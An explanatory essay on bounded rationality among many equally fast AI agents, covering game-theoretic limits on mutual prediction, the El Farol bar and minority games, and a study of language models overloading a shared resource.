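# Bounded Rationality Among Many Equally Fast AI Agents

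## What it means to be competent among equally fast agents

Bounded rationality means choosing as well as limited time, memory and information allow, which may fall short of the best possible choice. Economists and psychologists developed the idea to describe people, and computer scientists have since applied it to AI agents, which are programs that act toward a goal with little step-by-step direction from a person. An AI agent may compute far faster than a person thinks, so human limits are a poor guide to its own. But much of what it deals with may be its peers, other AI agents with similar speed and ability. As AI improves, each agent may get better at dealing with its peers. Or the peers may improve at the same rate, leaving each agent about as unable as before to predict what they will all do together.

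### The argument that capable agents do not have accidents

The definition of competence matters to a common argument about AI risk, which holds that an agent able to cause a catastrophe would be too competent to cause one by accident. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes this argument in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He was responding to the worry that a powerful AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town in the process. He argues that such stories need an AI "so brilliant" that it can rewire brains and "yet so imbecilic" that it wreaks havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He considers weighing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker intends to be parts of intelligence, so he doubts that a system without these abilities would have the powers the stories require.

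*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes Bill Hibbard making much the same argument in 2006 against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learns about happiness from pictures of smiling people and then fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. He replied to Hibbard that an AI runs the code it has, and there is no sensible second mind to catch the programmer's mistake. Loosemore sided with Hibbard, arguing that a really intelligent system would know that its own reasoning can go wrong and could not coherently dismiss its makers' protests.

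In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely less on the AI's intelligence than on the caution of the people who deploy it. They argue that organisations try a system on minor work before they trust it with anything consequential, and that a system that takes commands too literally would fail at that stage.

Writers use the word "accident" in two ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates accidents from misuse, where people deliberately cause harm, and from misalignment, where a system knowingly acts against its developers' intent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) applies "accidental" to any unintended harm, and notes that a system can do its task well and still cause what its designers wanted to avoid. The broader sense is the relevant one for a group of agents, since each may do its job well while the group produces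 a result nobody wanted.

The scenarios in this debate, such as those about a dam, a brain or a shop that sells paperclips, mostly involve one system dealing with people or an unchanging environment. They leave out the case in which other, equally fast systems cause most of what happens around it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, pointed out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. This weakens the argument from testing, because a system might pass every test it takes alone and still fail among other systems.

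There is also reason to doubt the competence of single systems. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that the longer the models they tested spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of error that came from inconsistency rather than a steady lean towards one wrong answer. Even agents without this flaw would have difficulty dealing with equally fast peers.

### Simon's account of limits

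Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who introduced bounded rationality, objected to the assumption in economics that people pick the best option open to them. He thought they usually "satisfice", meaning they search until they find an option that is good enough, then stop. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he wrote that one can approach choice through the properties of the chooser or through the environment in which they choose. He began with the chooser and planned a sequel on the environment. In *Models of Environment*, Miłkowski (2016) ranks the structure of the environment among the most important factors in the theory.

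Two decades later, Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* distinguished two kinds of rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the agent's goal under the given conditions, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. For example, a standard algorithm can find the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. The problem of finding the shortest tour through a long list of cities also has a correct answer, but there are too many possible tours for any computer to check them all, so a traveller needs a good procedure for finding a good tour.

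Simon described the limit on rationality as a relation between an enormously complex world and the mind's modest capacity to process information. A mind that is adequate in one environment can therefore be wholly inadequate in another.

For a business or a trader, the environment is largely other businesses and traders. Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, defined an economic actor's outer environment as the behaviour of other individuals, firms, markets or economies. If every actor becomes a thousand times faster, each has far more capacity but also faces an environment made of actors that are a thousand times faster. The definition of bounded rationality does not determine whether the gap between an actor's capacity and its environment gets smaller.

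Computer scientists, notably Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell, gave bounded rationality a stricter form. *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (Das, 2006) recommends this form as the right goal for designing agents. V(p, E) is the value that program p can expect to achieve in environment E. A program is "bounded optimal" if no other program with the same computing resources has a higher V(p, E). Among peers, E includes the peers' programs, so it changes whenever one of them upgrades, and a program that was bounded optimal before the upgrade may no longer be.

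Das uses slot machines to show how much depends on a steady environment. A gambler facing several machines must divide the pulls between testing machines and playing the best one so far. Mathematicians have an exact rule for this if each machine's odds never change and the gambler discounts future winnings at a constant rate. If the odds change over time, even defining optimal play becomes hard.

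### Three yardsticks

"Competent" can mean performing well on a fixed task, performing well against one peer, or being able to predict what all peers will jointly do.

Most tests measure performance on a fixed task. In an experiment Simon describes, people try to guess the next symbol in a random string of two symbols, 70% of them Xs. The string stays the same whoever is guessing. A one-line program that always guesses X would be right 70% of the time. People look for patterns instead and guess X about 70% of the time, so they are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

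A chess rating measures performance against an opponent who reacts. An upgraded chess program wins more games against its old rivals, but if a rival gets the same upgrade, the two are evenly matched again.

To foresee what its peers will jointly do, an agent has to predict a total, such as how many traders will sell or how many cars will take a road, that depends on everyone's predictions, including its own. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of the field, warns that an ill-suited test can make a competent system look incompetent. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, because a high score on a fixed task is weak evidence that an agent can predict what a crowd will do.

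Drivers who all use the same traffic app show how much measures of competence can diverge. Suppose 1,000 people commute from one suburb, either by a highway or by a back road. The highway takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. The back road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 25 cars. One morning 550 drivers choose the highway, which takes them 31 minutes, and 450 choose the back road, which takes 28. The old version of the app was off by several minutes, and most drivers ignored it. A new version measures both times to the second.

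If only one highway driver gets the new version, that driver switches roads and saves three minutes. If everyone gets it, all 1,000 drivers take the back road the next morning, and the trip takes 50 minutes. The app correctly records 50 minutes for the back road and 20 for the empty highway, so on the third morning they all take the highway, which now takes 40. As long as the drivers follow the latest reading, their commute alternates between 50 minutes and 40, though an even split would get everyone to work in 30. The app has improved at the fixed task of measuring traffic, and it gives a driver who has it an edge over one who doesn't, but it hasn't made any driver better at predicting what the others will do.

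Simon cites highway planning as an example of coordination by statistics. This works because driving patterns are stable, but an app that drivers share and trust can destroy that stability.

The example is deliberately harsh because its drivers never learn. A better app could forecast the effect of its own advice and send half the drivers each way. This is an engineering problem when there is only one app, but each of ten competing apps would also have to forecast the advice of the other nine, whose makers are trying to solve the same problem.

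### Best response and Nash equilibrium

In game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, a best response is the action that gives an agent the best outcome, given what the others do. If the other 999 commuters take the back road, the best response is to take the highway. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest. The even split is a Nash equilibrium because both roads take 30 minutes, and a driver who switched would arrive a second or two later.

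A Nash equilibrium need not be the best result for the group. If 583 cars took the highway, the average trip would fall to about 29.6 minutes, but the highway would take five minutes longer than the back road, so highway drivers would have a reason to switch.

Knowing the equilibrium also doesn't tell a particular driver which road to take. Every way of picking 500 drivers out of 1,000 for one road is an equilibrium, and there are vastly more of these than there are atoms in the observable universe. The drivers could do quite well without predicting each other's choices. If each tossed a coin, then on about two mornings in three the split would be within 16 cars of even and trips would take close to 30 minutes.

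### Two rival claims

Agents are comparably fast when each can observe, decide and act in roughly the same time as the others. Only their relative speed matters. A program that reacts within a millisecond is far faster than a person but comparably fast to another such program.

Relative improvement is the claim that as AI agents get better, each also copes better with an environment full of other AI agents. There is a decent case for it. Bridges, weather and people do not speed up along with the agents, so a more capable agent can handle them with less of its capacity and use the rest to deal with its peers. Better agents might also model one another more accurately or settle on shared conventions. Hammond and colleagues list both as research directions for addressing coordination failures. If relative improvement is true, upgrading every agent in a crowded setting should lead to fewer jams.

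Persistent shortfall is the claim that each agent stays unable to foresee the joint dynamics of its peers, however fast they all become. Joint dynamics means the behaviour of the whole system as its agents react to one another. The argument is that whatever helps one agent predict also helps its peers, who then act on their own better predictions and so change what there was to predict. Hammond and colleagues list feedback loops, cycles and chaos among the possible results, but do not give rates for them. Pinker offers some support, since he holds that knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality and not from running an algorithm faster. If persistent shortfall is true, upgrading every agent should leave each one's forecasts of the group about as wrong as before, and the surprises should arrive sooner.

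The two claims conflict, but not completely. The coin-tossing commuters cope well without foreseeing anything, so one can accept that the shortfall persists and still expect few disasters. Both claims also allow that an agent gains when it alone upgrades. They differ on upgrades that all the agents get, and the best evidence for deciding between them would come from a setting where speeds rose enormously while the leading agents stayed close to one another.

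### Why trading is the main evidence

Financial markets come closest to a setting with many equally fast agents. For about two decades, large numbers of fast programs have traded real money there while reacting to one another. The fastest belong to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. These firms have kept upgrading their programs to compete with each other, so a program that was exceptional one year could be average a few years later. Exchanges keep detailed records of orders and trades, which researchers can use to work out who reacted to what. The records also cover episodes that surprised participants, including the American flash crash of May 2010, when prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes.

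Markets are an imperfect stand-in for general AI agents. Most of the trading programs in the historical record follow narrow rules about prices and orders. Unlike agents built on language models, they cannot discuss a plan with a rival or explain themselves. Traders also have a reason to be hard to predict, because a rival who anticipates a large order can profit at the expense of whoever places it. Agents that share out roads or computing time may have more to gain from being predictable.

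## Why an agent cannot simulate a world of its equals

The most direct way to predict what other programs will do is to run copies of them ahead of time. A fast computer can easily do this for one slow program. With many equally fast peers, it takes too much computation, and if the peers try it too, it can fail no matter how much computation is available.

### The cost of running everyone else

Suppose 100 agents have identical computers and keep them fully busy. To simulate one peer exactly, an agent has to carry out every step the peer does, so simulating one second of the peer's activity takes one second of computing. Simulating one second of all 99 peers takes 99 seconds. An agent that started at noon would finish its forecast of the first second after noon at 12:01:39, 98 seconds after that second had ended.

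If every computer becomes 1,000 times faster, the old 99-second job takes about a tenth of a second. But the peers also carry out 1,000 times as many steps per second, so simulating one second of their activity still takes 99 seconds. If only one agent gets the faster computer, it can simulate a second of its peers' activity in 0.099 seconds and has the rest of the second to act on the result. The ratio of simulation time to simulated time depends on the number of peers and on how much faster the agent is than they are.

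This count assumes no shortcuts. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems that a computer can solve within a given time limit cannot be solved in much less time, but predicting a particular peer may not be one of them. Peers that sit idle or follow simple rules take less computation to simulate, and if all 99 run the same program on the same data, one simulation covers them all. The count also assumes that the agent has its peers' code and private data, which rivals have good reason to withhold.

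A single peer is much easier to predict. Scott Aaronson notes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict what he will do. She must hide her prediction until he has acted, because otherwise he could defy it. But Bob isn't trying to predict Alice in this example, and a peer usually would be.

### Two predictors playing matching pennies

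In the game of matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin at the same time. One player, the matcher, wins if both coins show the same side, and the other, the mismatcher, wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with the same time budget, and each has the other's code.

The matcher and the mismatcher could each try to run the other's program and respond to the result. If the matcher runs the mismatcher's program to the end, it takes more steps than the mismatcher, since it has to carry out all of the mismatcher's steps and then choose. If the mismatcher does the same, it takes more steps than the matcher. They can't both take more steps than the other. Instead, the matcher simulates the mismatcher simulating the matcher, and so on until time runs out. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano explain in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) that simulation stops working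 when two programs depend on each other's output.

The programs could cut the regress short. Suppose a level 0 program always plays heads, and a program at any higher level assumes its opponent is one level below it and responds to that. If both programs have time for the same number of levels, the results are as follows.

| Level of both programs | Matcher plays | Mismatcher plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
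| 0 | heads | heads | matcher |
| 1 | heads | tails | mismatcher |
| 2 | tails | tails | matcher |
| 3 | tails | heads | mismatcher |
| 4 | heads | heads | matcher |

Upgrading both programs by one level changes who wins without making either a better predictor. A program exactly one level deeper than its opponent always wins, but a program two levels deeper can lose. For example, a level 2 matcher plays tails and loses to a level 0 mismatcher, which plays heads, because the matcher is built to beat a level 1 opponent.

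The problem doesn't depend on this way of reasoning. Suppose each program predicts which side the other will play and chooses its best response. The matcher is right when the coins match, and the mismatcher is right when they differ. Exactly one of them is therefore right in every round, so their success rates add up to 100%, and faster computers cannot raise that total. If the two are equally good at predicting, each is right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

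In matching pennies, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Each player can then know the other's probabilities exactly and still be unable to guess its choice better than chance. "Predicting" a peer can therefore mean predicting its move or only its probabilities, and most of the theorems about learning use the second, easier standard.

Even unlimited computing time doesn't help both sides at once. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) shows how to construct, for any deterministic trading program that always returns an exact position, a series of prices on which every position loses money. In one example, the program buys a share, then bets on a fall, then stays out of the market. The price starts at 100 and moves by 10% at each step, to 90, 99 and 108.9, so the program loses 10 and then 9. Conversely,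 a trader who has the program that generates the prices can profit at every step, provided the price always moves. The side that can respond to the other's finished program wins, and both sides cannot do this at once. Svozil's prices are constructed for the proof and need not resemble a market in equilibrium.

David Wolpert proved a more general limit in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* (2000). If the inputs of two computers can vary independently, at least one of them cannot always predict the other correctly. This holds even if nothing connects them after they start.

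### How much bigger a player has to be

An agent can often see a rival's past moves but not its code. Game theorists have worked out how much larger than its opponent a player must be to exploit it from those moves alone. They model the players as finite automata, simple computers with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Two states are enough to copy the opponent's last move, and more states allow longer memory and more elaborate patterns.

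Suppose two players repeat matching pennies forever, scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so that tossing coins averages 0. One can use any automaton with up to *n* states and the other any automaton with up to *m*, where *m* is larger, and each may pick its automaton at random. Elchanan Ben-Porath's *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993) shows that as both sizes grow, the player with more states gains no long-run advantage if *m* is only a polynomial function of *n*, such as *n*⁵. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* (1997) shows more exactly that the player with fewer states can average 0 in the limit as long as (log *m*)/*n* goes to zero.

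The smaller player tosses a coin *n* times, writes down the results and repeats that string forever. The larger player has *m* states, so it can begin a pass through the string in at most *m* ways. The chance that any given one of these ways does noticeably better than break even against *n* random tosses shrinks exponentially with *n*. The larger player therefore needs exponentially many states before one of these ways is likely to succeed.

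Neyman also proved that a large enough exponential advantage is decisive. The larger player guesses a string of *n* moves and the length of a loop, trying again whenever a guess fails. Each guess has a probability of at least 1 in *n* × 2ⁿ of being right. The right guess keeps working forever because a player with *n* states must return to an earlier state within *n* moves.

Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found that the threshold for near-perfect prediction in matching pennies is about 2ⁿ states. With more than 2.001ⁿ states, the larger player wins almost every round. With about 1.999ⁿ, it wins slightly fewer, but still nearly all. How well a player can predict with a much smaller exponential advantage and how long the learning takes remained open questions.

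Each state added to the smaller player roughly doubles the size needed to predict it. Predicting an opponent with 20 states would take about a million states, and predicting one with 40 would take about a trillion. These figures are only a rough guide, because the theorems describe what happens as *n* grows without limit. Two players of equal size are far below that threshold, and doubling both moves them further from it.

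Alice needs only a little more computing power than Bob because she knows his program and what he is responding to. An automaton has to work out its opponent's program from the opponent's moves, which is why it needs exponentially more states than its opponent. This suggests that access to code could matter far more than speed. The automata results also concern an opponent that can randomize and is trying to be unpredictable. A delivery robot that wants others to get out of its way would be much easier to predict. The results also measure memory in states and put no limit on how fast the players think.

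### Learning to predict an opponent who is also learning

A player with unlimited memory could perhaps learn its opponent's strategy by observing it for long enough. The usual model is a Bayesian player, which starts with probabilities for its opponent's possible strategies and revises them after each round.

No such player can learn to predict every possible opponent. For any rule that forecasts the next move, there is an opponent that plays left whenever the rule gives left a probability of one half or less, and right otherwise. In every round, the probability the rule gives to the actual move is then at most one half. So a player can learn to predict only some strategies, and it will succeed only if its opponent uses one of them.

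Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that two reasonable requirements conflict. Both concern a set of "conventional" strategies, such as all those that a short program can carry out. Each player must be able to learn to predict any conventional strategy, and each must have a best response to its beliefs that is also conventional. The result covers games in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any other whatever the opponent does. If the players care mainly about the near future, no beliefs satisfy both requirements for both players. In matching pennies, this holds however patient the players are.

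The theorem assumes that the conventional set is "neutral". Roughly, this means the set doesn't depend on the payoffs or favour one player, and it includes trivial variants of its own strategies, such as the same program with heads and tails swapped. For each randomizing strategy in the set, there must also be a deterministic one that picks from the same moves.

In Nachbar's example of repeated matching pennies, each player assigns some probability to each of three conventional strategies the opponent might use: tossing a coin every round, always playing heads, or always playing tails. If the opponent opens with heads, the matcher's best plan is to keep playing heads, in case the opponent always does. The mismatcher's best plan is likewise to keep playing the opposite of the matcher's first move. Neither plan is one of the three strategies, because both depend on what the opponent did.

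If both players open with heads, then from then on the matcher always plays heads and the mismatcher always plays tails. The matcher has seen its opponent play both sides, so the only explanation it has left is that the opponent is tossing a coin. It regards heads as no worse than tails, so it may go on losing every round.

Adding more complicated strategies to the set doesn't help, because the best response becomes more complicated too. Of these results, this one comes closest to describing a general upgrade, in which each player can recognize more patterns but the other now behaves in ways that the larger set still leaves out. However, Nachbar claims only that failure cannot be ruled out, not that it is likely. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003) extends his impossibility result to a larger class of games.

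However, Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players need to be able to learn only the conventional strategies that would be optimal to play, rather than all of them. Under this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games, in which players gain by making compatible choices.

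In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a result that doesn't depend on the players' beliefs. They consider players who don't know exactly what their opponents want. In their example, A and B play matching pennies for snacks, and neither knows how much the other likes each snack. B buys A an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips.

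If both players choose a side for certain, they can't both have predicted correctly, for the reason given earlier. So for both to be good predictors, at least one must be randomizing. But a perfectly rational player randomizes only if its two options are exactly equal in value. Suppose B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127. B is indifferent only if

0.127 × (buying a cone) + 0.873 × (eating chips) = 0.127 × (drinking a coke) + 0.873 × (buying a shake),

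where each term in brackets stands for how much B values that outcome. At any point in the game only finitely many histories are possible, so there are only finitely many forecasts that B could have reached. If B's tastes come from a continuous range, the chance that they satisfy one of these equations exactly is zero.

This short proof works for players who consider only the current round, but Foster and Young needed a much longer one for players who plan ahead. Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every Nash equilibrium gives each action positive probability. A small random amount, drawn once, alters each payoff, and each player learns only its own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational, discount the future and learn only from observed actions. For almost all payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average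 squared error of its forecasts of the other's action probabilities does not go to zero. Play also fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium. The result holds for any learning rule and any amount of computing power.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of perfect rationality. It would not apply to a program that tossed a coin whenever two options were nearly equal, even though the program would lose almost nothing by doing so. It also does not apply to agents that can tell each other what they want or inspect each other's code. Some AI agents may therefore be easier to predict than Foster and Young's perfectly rational players.

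### The grain of truth problem

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a more hopeful result in 1993. If each player optimizes and gives some probability, however small, to the strategies its opponents are using, the players learn to predict each other and end up close to a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this small probability a "grain of truth". It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who consider the whole class possible. For a long time only toy examples were known. In one, two players play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates until a chosen round or until the other defects, then defects from then on. If the class also includes copying the opponent's last move, it no longer contains the players' best responses.

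*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a class containing every strategy a computer could carry out and the relevant best responses. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that any program can consult about any other program, including programs that consult the same device. Given a program and a number *p*, the oracle returns whether the program will output 1 with a probability above *p*. The answer must be correct unless the probability is exactly *p*, in which case it may be random. The oracle also determines what to assume about programs that never finish.

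The oracle avoids paradoxes because it can answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about which of two outputs the program is more likely to give, and then gives the other. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers at random with equal odds, the program gives each output half the time, and the answer is consistent. Randomization also ends the regress between two players, since each can query the oracle about the other instead of simulating the other.

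With this device, agents can learn to play well against each other even in a game whose rules they don't know. Leike and colleagues' agents use Thompson sampling. Each agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, acts on it for a while and then picks again. Over time, the probability that each agent is playing within any chosen margin of its best response approaches 1.

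But no computer program can be a reflective oracle. Some reflective oracles are "limit computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but there is no way to tell how close the current guess is. An agent with a deadline would have to act on a guess of unknown quality. The result therefore removes the logical obstacle to mutual prediction but does not reduce the amount of computation needed.

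Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved the case that Kalai and Lehrer posed, and supplied the missing proof. They also explain why their result doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility theorems. Their class of strategies violates Nachbar's condition on deterministic strategies, because it contains random strategies that no deterministic member can imitate. Foster and Young's argument fails here because the payoffs can't be arbitrary real numbers and the oracle can make two options exactly equal in value.

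In Wyeth and colleagues' analysis of matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round come to choose heads and tails with nearly equal odds. Although they have learned to predict each other as well as anyone can, each still mispredicts the next coin about half the time. The analysis also assumes that all the players consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption hard to justify but suggest that it might be reasonable for partly cooperative systems, such as members of a common culture.

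Agents may find it easier to predict others that are similar to them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies idealized agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can use what it knows about itself as evidence about others that work like it. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. The most general version of the theory shows that consistent mutual prediction is possible in principle, but it still relies on reflective oracles, which no real agent can compute.

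### Forecasts that need no simulation

Agents rarely need to know everything their peers will do. A program looking for a free server needs a rough count of how many others will want one, not their reasons. It could keep a running average for each of its 99 peers with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to simulate them. If the peers choose independently, many of its errors about individuals will cancel out in the total.

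Average behavior can be regular even when individual moves aren't. In a learning rule called fictitious play, each player assumes that its opponent's next move will follow the frequencies seen so far, and plays a best response to them. Foster and Young note that two such players in matching pennies approach 50% heads in the long run, although they never learn to predict each other's next move. An outside observer could forecast the totals quite well. But learning can also produce chaos, and Nachbar cites games with more players or more actions in which the frequencies never settle and the players miss cycles that are obvious from outside.

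An agent can also learn part of a pattern without learning the rest. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, considers a sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before it and the others may follow no computable rule. An ideal predictor with a reflective oracle learns to predict the repeated bits without having to explain the others. Kusum proves this for any computable rule that covers only some of the bits. This predictor is as unrealistic as the other oracle-based agents, but the principle is useful. For example, a trading program could learn that a rival always sells before the close without modelling anything else the rival does.

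Summaries work best when nobody reacts to them. An agent can use a summary to make a forecast with less computation than a simulation would take, but its peers can still make the same forecast and all act on it, as the drivers with the shared traffic app did.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems about persistent shortfall mostly concern two players with opposed interests. Such players cannot both predict each other's next move, however fast they are. If they can learn only from past moves, a modest advantage in memory gives no long-run benefit against an opponent that randomizes. Under Foster and Young's assumptions, at least one player never learns even the probabilities with which the other chooses its moves.

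Persistent shortfall is a broader claim about what many agents do together, and no theorem here establishes it. The 99-to-1 ratio is simple arithmetic, but it applies only to exact simulation. It doesn't imply that an agent must be bad at forecasting totals, or that its errors will stay the same size when everyone upgrades. Many agents also want to coordinate, and Norman's result suggests they have better prospects than players of matching pennies. The theorems also don't establish how much harm a wrong forecast does.

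## Many agents guessing what the others will do: the El Farol bar and the minority game

Since the 1990s, economists and physicists have studied how well agents can predict what a crowd will do, using games in which agents do well by avoiding the choice most others make. More recently, researchers have had language models play the same games.

### A bar with room for sixty

El Farol is a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that used to offer Irish music on Thursday nights. The economist W. Brian Arthur based a problem about crowding on it in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). In the problem, 100 people each decide every week whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up. They can't consult each other beforehand, and they know only how many came in past weeks. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 people to turn up, and stays home otherwise.

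Suppose everyone makes the same forecast. If it is below 60, all 100 people go, and the forecast is too low by at least 41. If it is 60 or more, nobody goes, and the forecast is too high by at least 60. A faster computer or a longer attendance record wouldn't help, because any shared forecast is wrong once everyone acts on it.

As in matching pennies, a shared forecast can still be right about probabilities. If each person has about a 60% chance of going, they can all correctly expect attendance to be near 60, but they can't tell whether it will be just above or just below 60, which is what they need to know to decide whether to go.

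Arthur simulated 100 agents who used different forecasts. Each had a random handful of simple predictors, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" or "the same as five weeks ago", and followed whichever had been most accurate so far. Average attendance always settled at 60. Regular cycles soon disappeared because agents who noticed one acted on it. At any time, about 40% of the predictors in use forecast more than 60 people and about 60% forecast fewer, but the predictors in use kept changing. An outside observer could forecast the average very well, but the agents kept having to drop predictors that no longer worked.

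Arthur anticipated the objection that these predictors were crude. He suggested testing programs that evolve more intelligent ones, but wrote that he "would be surprised" if this made a qualitative difference. That is close to the claim of persistent shortfall, but it was an expectation, not a result. His simulation also needed varied predictors, because if every predictor forecast fewer than 60 people, all 100 agents would go every week.

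### The minority game

In 1997, the physicists Challet and Zhang simplified the bar problem in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. In their game, an odd number of agents, N, simultaneously choose side A or side B, and each agent on the less crowded side wins a point. The agents know only which side won in each of the last m rounds, where m is the length of their memory, and not how many agents chose each side.

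A strategy is a table that lists every possible history of m rounds and gives a choice for each. With m = 3 there are 2³ = 8 histories, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible strategies. With m = 5 there are more than four billion. Each agent receives a few strategies at random when the game begins. It counts how often each strategy would have won and plays the one with the highest count.

If 1,001 agents split 500 to 501, the 500 win. If they split 100 to 901, only 100 win, although 400 more could have joined them without harming anyone. Large swings in the numbers on each side therefore waste chances to win.

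Some of Challet and Zhang's results support relative improvement. When they increased the memory m of all 1,001 agents from 6 to 8 to 10, the swings shrank each time. In a population with memories from 1 to 10, agents with longer memories won more often, although the advantage levelled off at about 6. They also let the population evolve by repeatedly replacing the worst player with a slightly altered copy of the best. The average memory started at 2, grew in what they call an arms race, and then levelled off.

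Variety mattered here as well. In one version, the replacements were exact copies of the best player, so the population eventually consisted of clones and the swings became very large.

### How far a longer memory helps

A wider set of simulations showed that longer memories stop helping the group at a certain point. Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, published in 1999, ran the game with 11 to 1,001 agents, usually for 10,000 rounds. They gave each agent two strategies and measured how much the size of one side varied from round to round. Relative to what coin tossing would produce, this variation depended almost entirely on one ratio:

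2ᵐ / N = (number of possible histories) / (number of agents)

With 101 agents and short memories, the swings were much larger than if everyone had tossed a coin. They shrank as memories grew and were smallest at m = 6, where the agents did better than coin tossers. With still longer memories, the swings grew again and slowly approached the coin-tossing level. For every number of agents, the swings were smallest when the ratio was near 0.5. *Econophysics* (2009), a review, gives a more exact value of about 0.337.

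Short memories cause trouble because many agents learn the same lesson. Suppose A won two rounds ago and B won the last one. The first time this history occurs, the agents split fairly evenly. Say A wins. Every strategy that prescribes A after this history gains a point, so the next time it occurs, an agent chooses B only if both its strategies prescribe B. About a quarter of the agents do so, and the other three-quarters choose A and lose. The strategies that prescribe B then gain a point, which evens the scores, and the cycle repeats. *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games* shows this alternation in a simulated game with m = 2, in which a given history led to a large minority on its odd occurrences and a very small one on its even occurrences.

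With m = 16 there are 65,536 histories, and the 101 agents hold only 202 strategies, a tiny fraction of those possible. Hardly any two strategies are alike, and each history seldom recurs, so the agents rarely learn the same lesson at the same time. Their choices become almost independent, like coin tosses. Between these extremes, the agents differ enough to avoid herding but still respond to the same history, so a group moving towards A can partly cancel out another moving towards B.

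Savit and colleagues also measured how well the past predicted the next winner, which separates the two rival claims more clearly. When 101 agents all had m = 4, each side won half the time after any four-round history, so the last four rounds contained no information about the next one. The last five rounds did contain information, but no agent could remember that far back. When everyone had m = 5, that information disappeared too, yet the swings were now smaller than with coin tossing. The longer memory had made the group less wasteful without making the next winner more predictable to its members.

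From m = 6 upwards, the history did contain information the agents could use, and some of them won more than half their rounds. So relative improvement holds in this game up to a point, and some agents gain foresight. That point depends on the number of agents, because each doubling requires one more round of memory to keep the ratio the same. For a million agents, the best memory would be about 18 or 19 rounds.

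A longer memory also enlarges the pool of strategies, which makes the agents less alike. A general increase in intelligence might not have this effect. Better language models might instead become more alike, and then the lesson of the short-memory game would apply.

### Language models sharing a scarce resource

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tests language models in a version of the bar problem. In every round, each of N agents either goes (requests one unit of a shared resource such as power or bandwidth) or stays away. The resource has room for C agents, and if more go, the round is an overload. An agent scores +1 if it goes when there is room or stays away from an overload, and −1 otherwise. It knows N, C, its own results and the attendance in the last 5 to 10 rounds, and is told to maximise its own total score. Each agent also gets one of six personality prompts,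 including cautious, contrarian, optimistic and neutral.

The 43 runs each had three or four agents and lasted 30 to 100 rounds. In the runs with four agents and room for two, larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku).

Mori and Johnson compared the models with agents that each go with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N is the number of agents, so that average demand equals capacity. With four agents and room for two, that probability is 1/2, and there are 16 equally likely outcomes. Exactly three agents go in four of these outcomes and all four go in one, so the overload rate is 5/16, or 31.25%.

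With three agents and room for one, each goes with probability 1/3. The chance that nobody goes is (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the chance that exactly one goes is 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 12/27. The other 7/27, or 25.9%, is the overload rate.

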